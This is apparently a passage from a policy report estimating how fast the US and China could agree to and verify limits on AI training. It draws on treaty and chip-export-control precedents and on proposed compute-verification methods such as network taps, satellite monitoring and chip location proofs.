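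The initiative is still operating, and more than 100 countries support it. China has stayed out because it doubts that some interceptions would be legal. The 11 founders could agree in 14 weeks partly because they already wanted the same thing and were mostly restricting others' trade.

### The Iran deal

Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, agreed on an interim deal in Geneva on 24 November 2013. When the deal took effect on 20 January 2014, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching uranium to 20%, a level from which it could reach weapons grade relatively quickly. By July, Iran had diluted or converted its whole stock of 20% uranium. In return, it got limited relief from sanctions.

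The interim deal changed Iran's behavior within eight weeks and gave the negotiators time to work on a full agreement. They missed deadlines in July 2014, November 2014 and June 2015 before finishing on 14 July 2015. Congress then had 60 days to review the deal, under a law it had already passed. Majorities in both houses opposed the deal, but opponents in the Senate couldn't get the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

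Iran then removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed these steps, and the main nuclear sanctions were lifted that day. The inspectors could check the steps quickly because they had worked in Iran for years.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its uranium stock, and in February 2021 it ended the extra access the deal had given inspectors. Iran had put most of the centrifuges it removed under the deal into storage, which made it easier to expand its nuclear program again.

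### Forty-seven years of provisional application

The 23 countries that finished their tariff talks in October 1947 expected the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to be temporary and planned for an International Trade Organization to take it over. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, applied it provisionally from 1 January 1948, about two months after agreeing on the text. The tariff cuts covered roughly a fifth of world trade. For the United States, the GATT was also an executive agreement, based on the president's existing authority to cut tariffs.

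Congress never approved the planned organization, and President Truman gave up on it in 1950. Governments went on applying the GATT provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in January 1995. Any member could leave on 60 days' notice, but few did, because they would have lost the lower tariffs.

Inspectors weren't necessary, because exporters notice when a foreign government charges them too much and their own governments can complain. But starting early meant applying the agreement provisionally, so members had to follow many of the rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. Some of the resulting exceptions lasted for decades. An AI treaty that took effect the same way might not bind a country whose laws gave its government no power over training runs.

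Provisional application can also let inspections start earlier. A 1990 treaty limiting tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe still lacked some ratifications in July 1992, when its members began applying it provisionally. Inspectors started work almost four months before the treaty entered into force.

### Whether quick agreements are quickly undone

Agreements made quickly can also be undone quickly, as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal shows. Hollis notes that a government can usually end a nonbinding agreement immediately, without legal penalty. But some quick agreements have lasted a long time, and presidents have also abandoned treaties that the Senate had approved.

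| Agreement | Form | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | Provisional application | 47 years | The World Trade Organization replaced it |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Political commitment | 35 years so far, at least in part | No formal end |
| INF Treaty | Ratified treaty | 31 years | US withdrawal, August 2019 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Ratified treaty | Almost 30 years | US withdrawal, June 2002 |
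| Proliferation Security Initiative | Political commitment | 23 years so far | Still operating |
| Open Skies Treaty (surveillance flights) | Ratified treaty | Almost 19 years, for the United States | US withdrawal, November 2020 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2 years 4 months, for the United States | US withdrawal, May 2018 |

None of the three treaty withdrawals required a Senate vote. The treaties did add six months' notice, which would be a valuable warning in a fast takeoff, but less valuable if the country leaving had already prepared to race ahead. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

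These seven are a small, hand-picked group, and presidents often choose a political commitment because the Senate would reject a treaty. The Iran deal may therefore have ended early more because so many American politicians opposed it than because of its legal form. Insisting on a treaty would probably have produced no deal. Still, its legal form made leaving easier. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists reputational costs among the reasons negotiators might still want a binding agreement.

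Bradley and colleagues suggest that nonbinding agreements work well when each side can respond to cheating by stopping its own cooperation. They are riskier when one side has to pay or act first. In a mutual pause in AI training, either country could respond to cheating by resuming, but if one side had secretly continued for six months, resuming might not let the other catch up.

But an agreement may not need to last for decades to be useful. An AI agreement that lasted as long as the Iran deal would outlast a fast takeoff if it took effect when the takeoff began.

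### The equivalent steps in China

China's cabinet, the State Council, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators that usually meets every two months, ratifies the important ones by simple majority. A 1990 law on treaty-making lists which treaties need the committee's vote, including those on peace, borders and extradition, and any that conflict with existing Chinese law. Some other agreements need only the State Council's approval. Ministries can conclude less important ones themselves and register them with the foreign ministry.

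In China, an agreement to limit AI training would probably go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. A vote there would be a much smaller obstacle than a US Senate vote, because the Communist Party's leaders control the outcome. It would be harder to persuade those leaders, the ministries and the military. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and still hasn't ratified it, most likely because the leadership is waiting for the United States. Avoiding ratification would therefore save time mainly in the United States.

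China also makes political commitments. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise other governments can't verify. A binding treaty doesn't guarantee that China will consider itself bound, either. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman said the 1984 declaration with Britain on Hong Kong, which both countries had ratified, no longer had any practical significance.

### Bargaining and verification

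Avoiding ratification would have saved about ten of the 21 months between New START's first talks and its entry into force. It would have saved about an eighth of the time for SALT I, and only two months out of more than eight years for the Partial Test Ban. The rest of the time went to bargaining, which a change of legal form doesn't shorten. The Iran deal still took 20 months to negotiate after the interim deal, and European governments had been negotiating with Iran about its nuclear program since 2003.

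Governments can sign sooner by leaving the hardest questions for later, as the United States and Iran did again in 2026. Their presidents signed the Islamabad memorandum on 17 June to end a war between the two countries, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). Stuster's *Ceasefire Without End* (2026) puts the war's length at 110 days. Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) reports that the memorandum left the question of how to wind down Iran's nuclear program to 60 days of further talks.

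The memorandum provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision (Small Wars Journal, *Trust, Then Verify Later*, 2026). A week after the signing, the head of the IAEA expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). By 4 July the fighting had resumed, according to Geo News' *The Islamabad MoU* (2026). In September Iran was still talking about reviving the memorandum (Dunya News, *Iran says efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US*, 2026).

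The IAEA already had inspectors who knew how to measure enriched uranium and had visited the sites. Governments have no comparable inspectors for AI data centers. Two presidents could announce a limit on AI training within days, but someone would still have to work out how to check compliance, build the equipment and get permission to install it.

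## The US, Dutch and Japanese chip export controls

Governments have already acted together once on AI hardware, though only to keep it from a rival. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Japan's rules on such machines took effect nine and a half months later, and the Dutch rules after almost eleven months. An international limit on AI hardware is unlikely to be easier to arrange, because these three countries are close allies, used existing laws and didn't need China's agreement.

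### Why three countries were enough

Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The committee wants tighter export controls on China, but its sales figures come from the companies.

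Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are the hardest chipmaking machines to replace. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 99% of the main types in 2019. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government stopped licensing their export to China in 2019. In 2022 China could still buy the next best kind, immersion deep ultraviolet machines.

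American companies dominate other steps, such as etching the silicon and depositing thin layers on it. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. China had almost no other source of equipment. Its own companies supplied only 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. South Korea and Germany make some equipment and important parts, but the controls could start without those countries.

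### From the American rules to the allied ones

The United States consulted its allies but then acted alone, because Chinese chipmakers were already buying equipment as fast as they could and the Biden administration wanted to show that it wouldn't ask allies to bear costs that American companies were spared. CSIS calls this a major diplomatic gamble, because Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken the sales that American companies gave up.

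Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington in late January 2023. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access* reported a deal 16 weeks after the US issued its own rules. The White House wouldn't confirm it, according to Fortune (2023), and some officials preferred to call it an understanding. The three governments published no text, which probably made Chinese retaliation less likely and left nothing to ratify.

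Each ally then wrote its own regulations. The usual forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes that adding an item there can take up to three years. The two governments instead acted under existing laws without needing a parliamentary vote. The Dutch used an EU rule that lets a member restrict exports for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law.

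| US rule | Allied rule | Announced | In force | Time after the US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Japan: 23 types of equipment | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 9½ months |
| 7 October 2022 | Netherlands: the more advanced immersion machines | 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Almost 11 months |
| 17 October 2023 | Netherlands: two older immersion machines | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | Almost 11 months |
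| 2 December 2024 | Netherlands: some measuring and inspection equipment | 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | 4 months |

In the first round, the countries took less time to reach the understanding than to carry it out. Japan needed almost six more months to bring its controls into force, and the Netherlands just over seven. Some of that time was deliberate notice. Japan issued its final rules two months before they took effect, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Dutch also allowed two months, and the minister responsible said companies needed time to adapt, according to the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

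The Dutch controls took effect in September 2023, but the government gave ASML licenses to keep shipping the newly restricted machines to China until the end of the year. China therefore kept receiving some of them for almost 15 months after the American rules.

Japan has tightened its rules three more times, in May 2025, October 2025 and February 2026, according to Hamamoto (2026). These changes are harder to match with particular American ones. Japan's trade ministry, METI, issued the most recent in November 2025, again three months before it took effect.

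### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, just before the allied rules began. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

ASML's sales changed in the same direction.

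| Share of ASML's machines that went to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Older "dry" lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

These shares are based on the number of machines. China's share of ASML's sales revenue was lower, at 36% in 2024, because it could buy only the cheaper machines.

The controls stopped some sales. Chinese orders for two of the restricted immersion models fell to zero in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. But orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. That model can also make fairly advanced chips, though less efficiently, and the United States required licenses only for sales to certain factories.

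It is hard to say how much of this buying was stockpiling, because China was expanding its production of ordinary chips anyway and ASML was partly filling a backlog of old orders. But in July 2024 ASML's chief executive expected Chinese purchases to fall because buyers were struggling to "digest" what they had, and a Lam Research executive described customers building up stocks, as CSIS reports. The United States had also said it would update its controls every year, which gave Chinese companies a reason to keep buying early.

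Stockpiles of chips have helped Chinese AI companies too. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model released in May 2024 on Nvidia chips bought before October 2022. It trained its better-known R1 model on a slightly weaker chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States updated its rules in October 2023.

If governments announced a limit on AI hardware six months ahead, they would probably set off the same rush, and companies might also hurry to finish their largest training runs. The Dutch rule of September 2024 avoided most of the problem by taking effect the day after its announcement. Governments could instead limit the chips a company may use, including those it already owns, but they would then have to know where those chips were.

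### Where the rules didn't match

American, Dutch and Japanese companies still faced different rules. An American company that wants to sell advanced equipment to a Chinese chipmaker can expect a refusal. The Dutch government decides case by case, and its *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that the measure is "not an export ban". Japan's rules apply to every destination, but Jiji Press' *Japan's Tighter Semiconductor Export Controls to Take Effect in July* (2023) reports a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, not including China. Japan also doesn't control re-exports by the buyer, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s new chip equipment export rules take effect*.

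The United States also keeps a list of companies that need special permission to buy American technology. Its allies have nothing as broad. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions at the time, while Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American figure had fallen by more than half since 2022, and the combined figure for the other two had more than tripled. These sales were generally legal, but they show how companies in one allied country can gain when another country's rules are stricter.

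The controls also leave a gap in servicing. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, and since October 2022 Americans have needed a license to support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment is foreign. The Netherlands and Japan didn't put the same restriction on their own citizens, and ASML has a repair center in Beijing. A country that can't buy new machines can keep its old ones running for longer if it can still get them serviced.

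American companies also found ways around American rules. The early controls often covered only goods shipped from the United States, and the toolmakers increasingly shipped from factories abroad. CSIS estimates that their equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China in 2021, and 3.1 times by 2024. Some of the increase may have happened for ordinary business reasons, but people in the industry told CSIS that much of it began as a legal way to avoid the controls.

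Washington has dealt with these differences through both persuasion and threats. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States can require a license for foreign-made equipment that depends on American technology. In December 2024 it extended the rule to equipment containing almost any modern chip, but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. It could have used the rule to impose its own controls on ASML much sooner, though this would probably have done some harm to the alliance.

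Members of Congress now want to use that power. The proposed MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls, and would cover immersion machines and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

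Dutch ministers travelled to Washington about the bill at least twice by June 2026. In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) describes an unusually coordinated appeal from Dutch MPs in early December. Another quick understanding like the one reached in January 2023 looks much less likely while this dispute lasts.

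### Four years to cover rented chips

Some of the delays didn't involve allies. The October 2022 rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers outside China. The United States didn't issue general controls on such rentals until 16 November 2026, more than four years later.

Under the new rule, suppliers need a license for any data center in the world that exceeds a set amount of computing power and serves companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". If that is the sum of the chips' official performance ratings, about 760 of Nvidia's H100s would reach it. Data centers that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a license, and recommendation systems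 for online shops and social media are exempt.

Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion to China. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. According to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must also identify their end users. That would give the United States some information about who uses the chips, but only if the data centers report honestly.

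### Slow for allies or fast for costly rules

This history can be read as discouraging, because the three governments took most of a year even though they trusted one another, had only a handful of companies to regulate, and had ministers who could act without new laws. A fast takeoff could be over in that time. The governments also left gaps that they were still arguing about in late 2026. Adding less friendly countries, or asking every country to limit its own AI companies, would presumably take longer.

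Others might reasonably call it fast. The China Project's *Japan and the Netherlands join U.S. chip curbs to China* warned in early 2023 that the changes could take years to implement. The controls were also expensive for the allies. TechHQ's *Japan gets into bed with US in chip row* (2023) reports that Japan exported about $28 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2022, with more than 30% going to China, though the new rules covered only part of that. In July 2023 China announced curbs on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in apparent retaliation. Exporters also got two months' notice of the controls, so nobody was treating the matter as an emergency.

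The later rounds support this second reading. In the round that began in December 2024, the Dutch government announced its rule about six weeks after the American one, and most of the remaining delay was the notice period before the rule took effect. If the government had given one day's notice, as it did the previous September, the whole process would have taken about six weeks. But the change was small. According to Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment*, it covered a limited number of technologies and only a few Dutch companies.

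Europe's response to the invasion of Ukraine was faster and much broader. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and the EU's governments unanimously adopted new export controls the next day. They had prepared for weeks while Russian troops gathered at the border, and Russia was a much smaller customer for advanced technology than China. Allies who had prepared this way for an AI emergency, and already agreed on what to restrict, could probably restrict hardware within weeks. Without that agreement, the nine to eleven months that the chip controls took in 2022–2023 seem a better guide.

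Restricting equipment would also take a long time to affect AI, because China kept the machines it had already bought and could go on making chips with them. Some of those machines were still waiting to be installed in 2024. Restrictions on chips take effect sooner, and restrictions on rented computing power could take effect almost immediately. In a takeoff lasting months, a ban on new lithography machines might make little difference.

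### What a deal with China would add

The three governments restricted China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment without limiting their own AI companies. They never had to persuade China to accept the terms, admit inspectors or believe that the United States was complying with limits of its own. The case is therefore weak evidence about how long it would take to negotiate a mutual limit on AI training.

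Sales lost to the export controls were also easier to replace than sales lost to a general AI slowdown would be. ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that if China couldn't expand its chip production, the factories "would be built somewhere else". If the United States and China both agreed to stop buying AI chips, manufacturers would have no other customers of that size.

The same coalition could still support a US–China agreement by keeping large amounts of advanced hardware from countries that stayed outside it. The coalition could also pressure a government that refused to negotiate, though that government might respond by building its own supply. In 2015, years before the controls, China set targets for making its own lithography machines, so the coalition's advantage may not last.

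New controls don't necessarily end diplomacy between the United States and China. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the United States issued its rule on remote access.

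## How long it would take to verify limits on AI computing

Export controls require governments to watch what companies sell. A limit on AI training would also require them to check what chips are doing inside another country's data centers. Governments could exchange lists of data centers and begin site visits within months, and satellites can already find the biggest sites. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a model. The people developing equipment to check this in existing data centers expect to need another year or two, and building the checks into new chips would take longer.

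### What an agreement would have to check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists many things that governments might want to confirm about an AI system, from its safety tests to the compute behind it. To verify a limit on training, governments would mainly need to know where the chips are, whether those chips are training a large model, and how much compute a training run has used.

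The same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions (inference) the next, and an inspector can't tell which they are doing by looking at them. An inspector also can't determine how much computing a run uses from a short visit, because the amount depends on how long the run lasts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 operations as an example of a first ceiling. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they would reach that ceiling in about 29 days, while 1,000 such chips would take about 290 days. To enforce the ceiling, inspectors would need records covering months, and would have to know whether the chips had worked on one model or several.

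Nobody currently checks training compute totals independently. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* points out that rules based on training compute rely on developers' own reports.

Developers' reports could misdescribe a training run, or leave out computing done on declared chips or in an undeclared data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks against such cheating, including security features inside chips, attached monitoring devices, and whistleblower programs. The layers are meant to be independent enough that a developer who got past one would still have to get past the others. Many of them have yet to be built.

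In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that governments could not verify rules on computing in data centers if the rules began immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere they say "a few years". They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centers, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules cover even military and intelligence uses. Governments could probably verify an agreement sooner if it covered only the largest commercial sites.

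### Declarations, visits and satellites

The simplest approach is for each government to declare its AI data centers and chips, then let the other side visit and count them. Inspectors could compare the count with the sales records of chip designers and factories. This requires people and permission but no new technology. New START's inspectors, who had years of practice, started within about two months, while the chemical weapons body spent four years preparing. Counting chips takes less training than sampling chemicals, so it seems possible to start inspections within a few months if both governments are willing.

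Satellites can monitor data centers without permission. *Data Centers*, published by the research group Epoch AI, already estimates the power, compute and cost of the world's largest AI data centers from satellite images and building permits. For *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists studied two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee. The activity visible in the images didn't always match what the companies had announced, so they can reveal a false declaration.

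Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips a site is running. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a data center at full power could be either training a model or answering users' questions. Power readings are most useful if the agreement requires a site to shut down, because a site that draws almost no power isn't training anything.

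### Slowing the links between chips

Most governments would rather not shut down services that millions of people use, so they could make training difficult while letting inference continue. The chips training a model exchange huge updates with one another, whereas inference mostly involves sending text in and out. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update stored at one byte per parameter takes 2.5 seconds to send at 400 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of the fast cables between racks of chips. If the connection were limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending the same update would take more than a day.

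*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, assesses which methods governments could install securely with a year's preparation. It concludes that removing high-speed cables and adding devices that cap data speeds both qualify. These conclusions are informed opinion rather than an engineering schedule, since the writer spent about a week on the question and describes the post as unpolished.

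Slower links might not be enough on their own, because developers could look for training methods that need less communication. The post estimates that finding such methods would take at least a year if governments combined slower links with stricter checks, but that AI doing the research could find them much faster. This would be a serious weakness during a takeoff.

### Recording what goes in and out

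A stricter check would record the data passing through a data center's cables. A *network tap* copies the traffic, and a small computer turns each piece into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The other government receives only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the data center's owner has to produce the original data and re-run the work in a sealed environment. If the result matches, the chips were doing what the owner said.

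Inspectors can keep costs down by re-running a random sample of jobs. If they re-run one job in every thousand, someone who runs 5,000 forbidden jobs has about a 0.7% chance (0.999^5000) of escaping detection. This calculation assumes that the taps capture all the traffic and that honest jobs always give the same result when re-run. Neither is easy to guarantee, and an innocent fault could look like cheating.

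*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a verification system for existing data centers. The system could in principle be built from parts already on sale. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet installed a complete system to test these design targets.

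In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that using taps to monitor the links between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. Much more data flows inside the building, so taps there would probably have to be installed in stages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring only the outside links, using a gateway that records everything entering or leaving, but that design has also not been built yet.

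Some supporting methods are further behind. Inspectors might want to erase a rack's memory regularly so that nobody could build up a secret model there. In an early test by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, provably erasing one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Zero-knowledge proofs would let an owner prove what a program did without revealing the data. But in one recent experiment with tiny models, producing the proof took over a million times as long as running the model. Random checks would reduce the work, since an owner would have to prove only a small sample.

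### Attached devices and new chips

A security processor attached to each chip could report what the chip was doing or stop it from exceeding a limit. In a design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the processor and chip share a tamper-resistant case, and the processor's plans are public so that both sides of an agreement can inspect them. The processor could enforce different rules as the agreement changed.

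The data center's owner physically holds the device and, if that owner is a government, has plenty of time and money to break it. Cankaya thinks complete protection against such an owner is unlikely soon, if ever, and so wants cameras, sensors or guards watching the equipment continuously. Even a good device would therefore depend partly on inspectors and their access to the site.

The most ambitious option is to build limits into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a set number of operations, or that need a renewable license to keep working. They acknowledge that mechanisms that involve hardware changes are the least ready to deploy. Cankaya says that lead times for AI hardware run to years, and that nobody has worked out how to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage. The American and Chinese governments would each have to believe that chips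 designed or made in the other country had not been sabotaged.

A simpler feature would confirm where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a MIRI report, finds that secure location proofs would need new chips or an added processor, as well as better protection against tampering. Anyone who extracted the key could have a computer in one country answer for a chip in another.

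### If only new chips carried the feature

Even after factories start adding a feature to every new chip, older chips without it remain in use. How long it takes to cover most of the world's compute depends on how fast the total grows and how soon companies retire old chips. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes frequent hardware upgrades as one of the main costs of AI data centers, so replacement is fairly quick by the standards of heavy industry.

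Suppose companies retire a fifth of the original chips each year. If total compute grows by a factor of g a year, the share of compute without the feature after t years is (1 − 0.2t)/g^t, which reaches zero after five years.

| Growth in total compute | Half covered | 90% covered | 99% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 9 months | 2.4 years | 4.1 years |
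| Doesn't grow | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 5 years |

These times start when every new chip has the feature. If designing, testing and producing such chips takes two years and compute doubles annually, reaching 90% coverage takes 4.4 years. A successful limit on chip purchases would slow this down, because coverage would then depend on replacing old chips. The other side would also want proof that retired chips had been destroyed rather than sold.

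Fitting devices to existing data centers avoids most of this wait. If the devices took two years to develop and six months to install, they could cover the declared sites in two and a half years. Installation could start with the largest sites, where an illegal training run would be easiest.

### American chip-security laws

Congress has considered location checks for a different purpose, catching smuggled chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The department would also have a year to study further security features, which it could then require.

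The first deadline suggests that the bill's sponsors thought a basic version was nearly ready. Nvidia had built optional software for estimating a chip's location by December 2025. But the bill was about exports, so it wouldn't cover chips in American data centers, and knowing a chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a model. A check good enough to catch smugglers might fail against a government that owned the chips.

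China reacted badly even to the proposal. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's H20 chips contained backdoors, citing calls in Congress for tracking features. If the United States requires such features unilaterally, China may be less willing to accept similar ones in a treaty.

### How firm the estimates are

The most specific figure for fitting checks to existing data centers comes from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China slowdown. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of its text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the technology in its verification supplement would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organizations working on this technology, which suggests that he knows something about the field but also has a reason to be optimistic.

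| Method | Published estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | In use now | Epoch AI's estimates for existing sites |
| Removing or slowing fast links | Within a year | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, one writer's judgment |
| Re-running a sample of outputs | Probably within a year | The same judgment |
| Plan A's equipment for existing data centers | One to two years to develop | Alexander's summary of the plan |
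| Network taps and sealed re-running | Weeks or months to install | Cankaya's design target |
| Rules on all data-center computing | A few years, or five of serious effort | Harack and colleagues' analysis under pessimistic assumptions |
| Limits built into new chips | Years | Ordinary lead times for AI hardware, according to Cankaya |

One to two years looks optimistic given how little work was under way in 2026. Amodo Design graded the 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's approach requires. According to *Fides*, an open-source program that simulates part of the system, four were active and most of the others had not started or were off track. Six tasks are entirely physical, such as installing taps and shielding equipment against leaks, so better software won't finish them. In *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (2026), the AI Futures Project says parts of the equipment are in progress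 but more work is needed.

Some early trials are under way. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the instruments and will publish both successes and failures. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. More money would let engineers work on more of the 17 tasks at once, though it might do less to shorten the testing.

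Both governments would also have to trust the results. The closest precedent may be the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site to compare their methods. They agreed to the experiment in December 1987, carried out the tests in August and September 1988, and signed detailed verification rules in June 1990. This took two and a half years, even though both countries had been measuring nuclear explosions for decades.

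American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues group the options into oversight, technical proof and monitoring of infrastructure. They say the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop the tools in a way both would trust. If each country developed its own tools in secret, the two might have to repeat the testing together.

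### Whether crude checks would do for a first pause

Governments might be able to begin before the system is finished. They could shut down or disconnect the largest training clusters, send inspectors to watch them, and use satellites to look for others. A first pause on these terms would give engineers time to install better equipment. The Alignment Forum post similarly argues that if governments spend a year preparing quick measures, and those measures hold for another year, engineers will have had two years to work on something stronger.

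Cheating matters more the longer a pause lasts. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A country that secretly kept working with a tenth of its compute would then make about one month of progress during a six-month pause, or three to seven weeks across that range. Over five years, it would make about ten months of progress. A government could reasonably refuse the risk of a ten-month gain but accept the risk of a one-month gain, particularly if the alternative was an unrestricted race.

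Cankaya is more skeptical of crude checks, because totals such as the share of compute used for training reveal little about whether anyone is breaking detailed rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify each job. That requirement seems right for an agreement that lets data centers keep running while banning certain uses, but too strict for a short shutdown, where inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off.

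The political objection is harder to answer. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that even with Plan A's checks, each side would have to trust the other's first declaration, the inspectors and monitoring hardware, and whoever settles disputes. Each would also have to believe that inspections were not a cover for spying. Crude checks can make that harder to believe, because a person walking through a data center may see more than a sealed device would reveal.

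Each government also has to believe it would detect a violation in time to respond. The country that is behind might accept weak checks because a pause stops its rival from pulling further ahead, but the leader has more to lose if the other side cheats. Crude checks seem most plausible for short, renewable pauses with the largest clusters switched off, since a government that became suspicious could decline to renew.

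### Hidden data centers

Verification equipment inside declared data centers would not detect hidden ones. Plan A predicts that nearly all existing chips can be traced, because most are in enormous buildings and customer records should lead to the rest. Alexander puts the traceable share at 98.5%. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before a deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes that the US government carries out Plan A's policies well.

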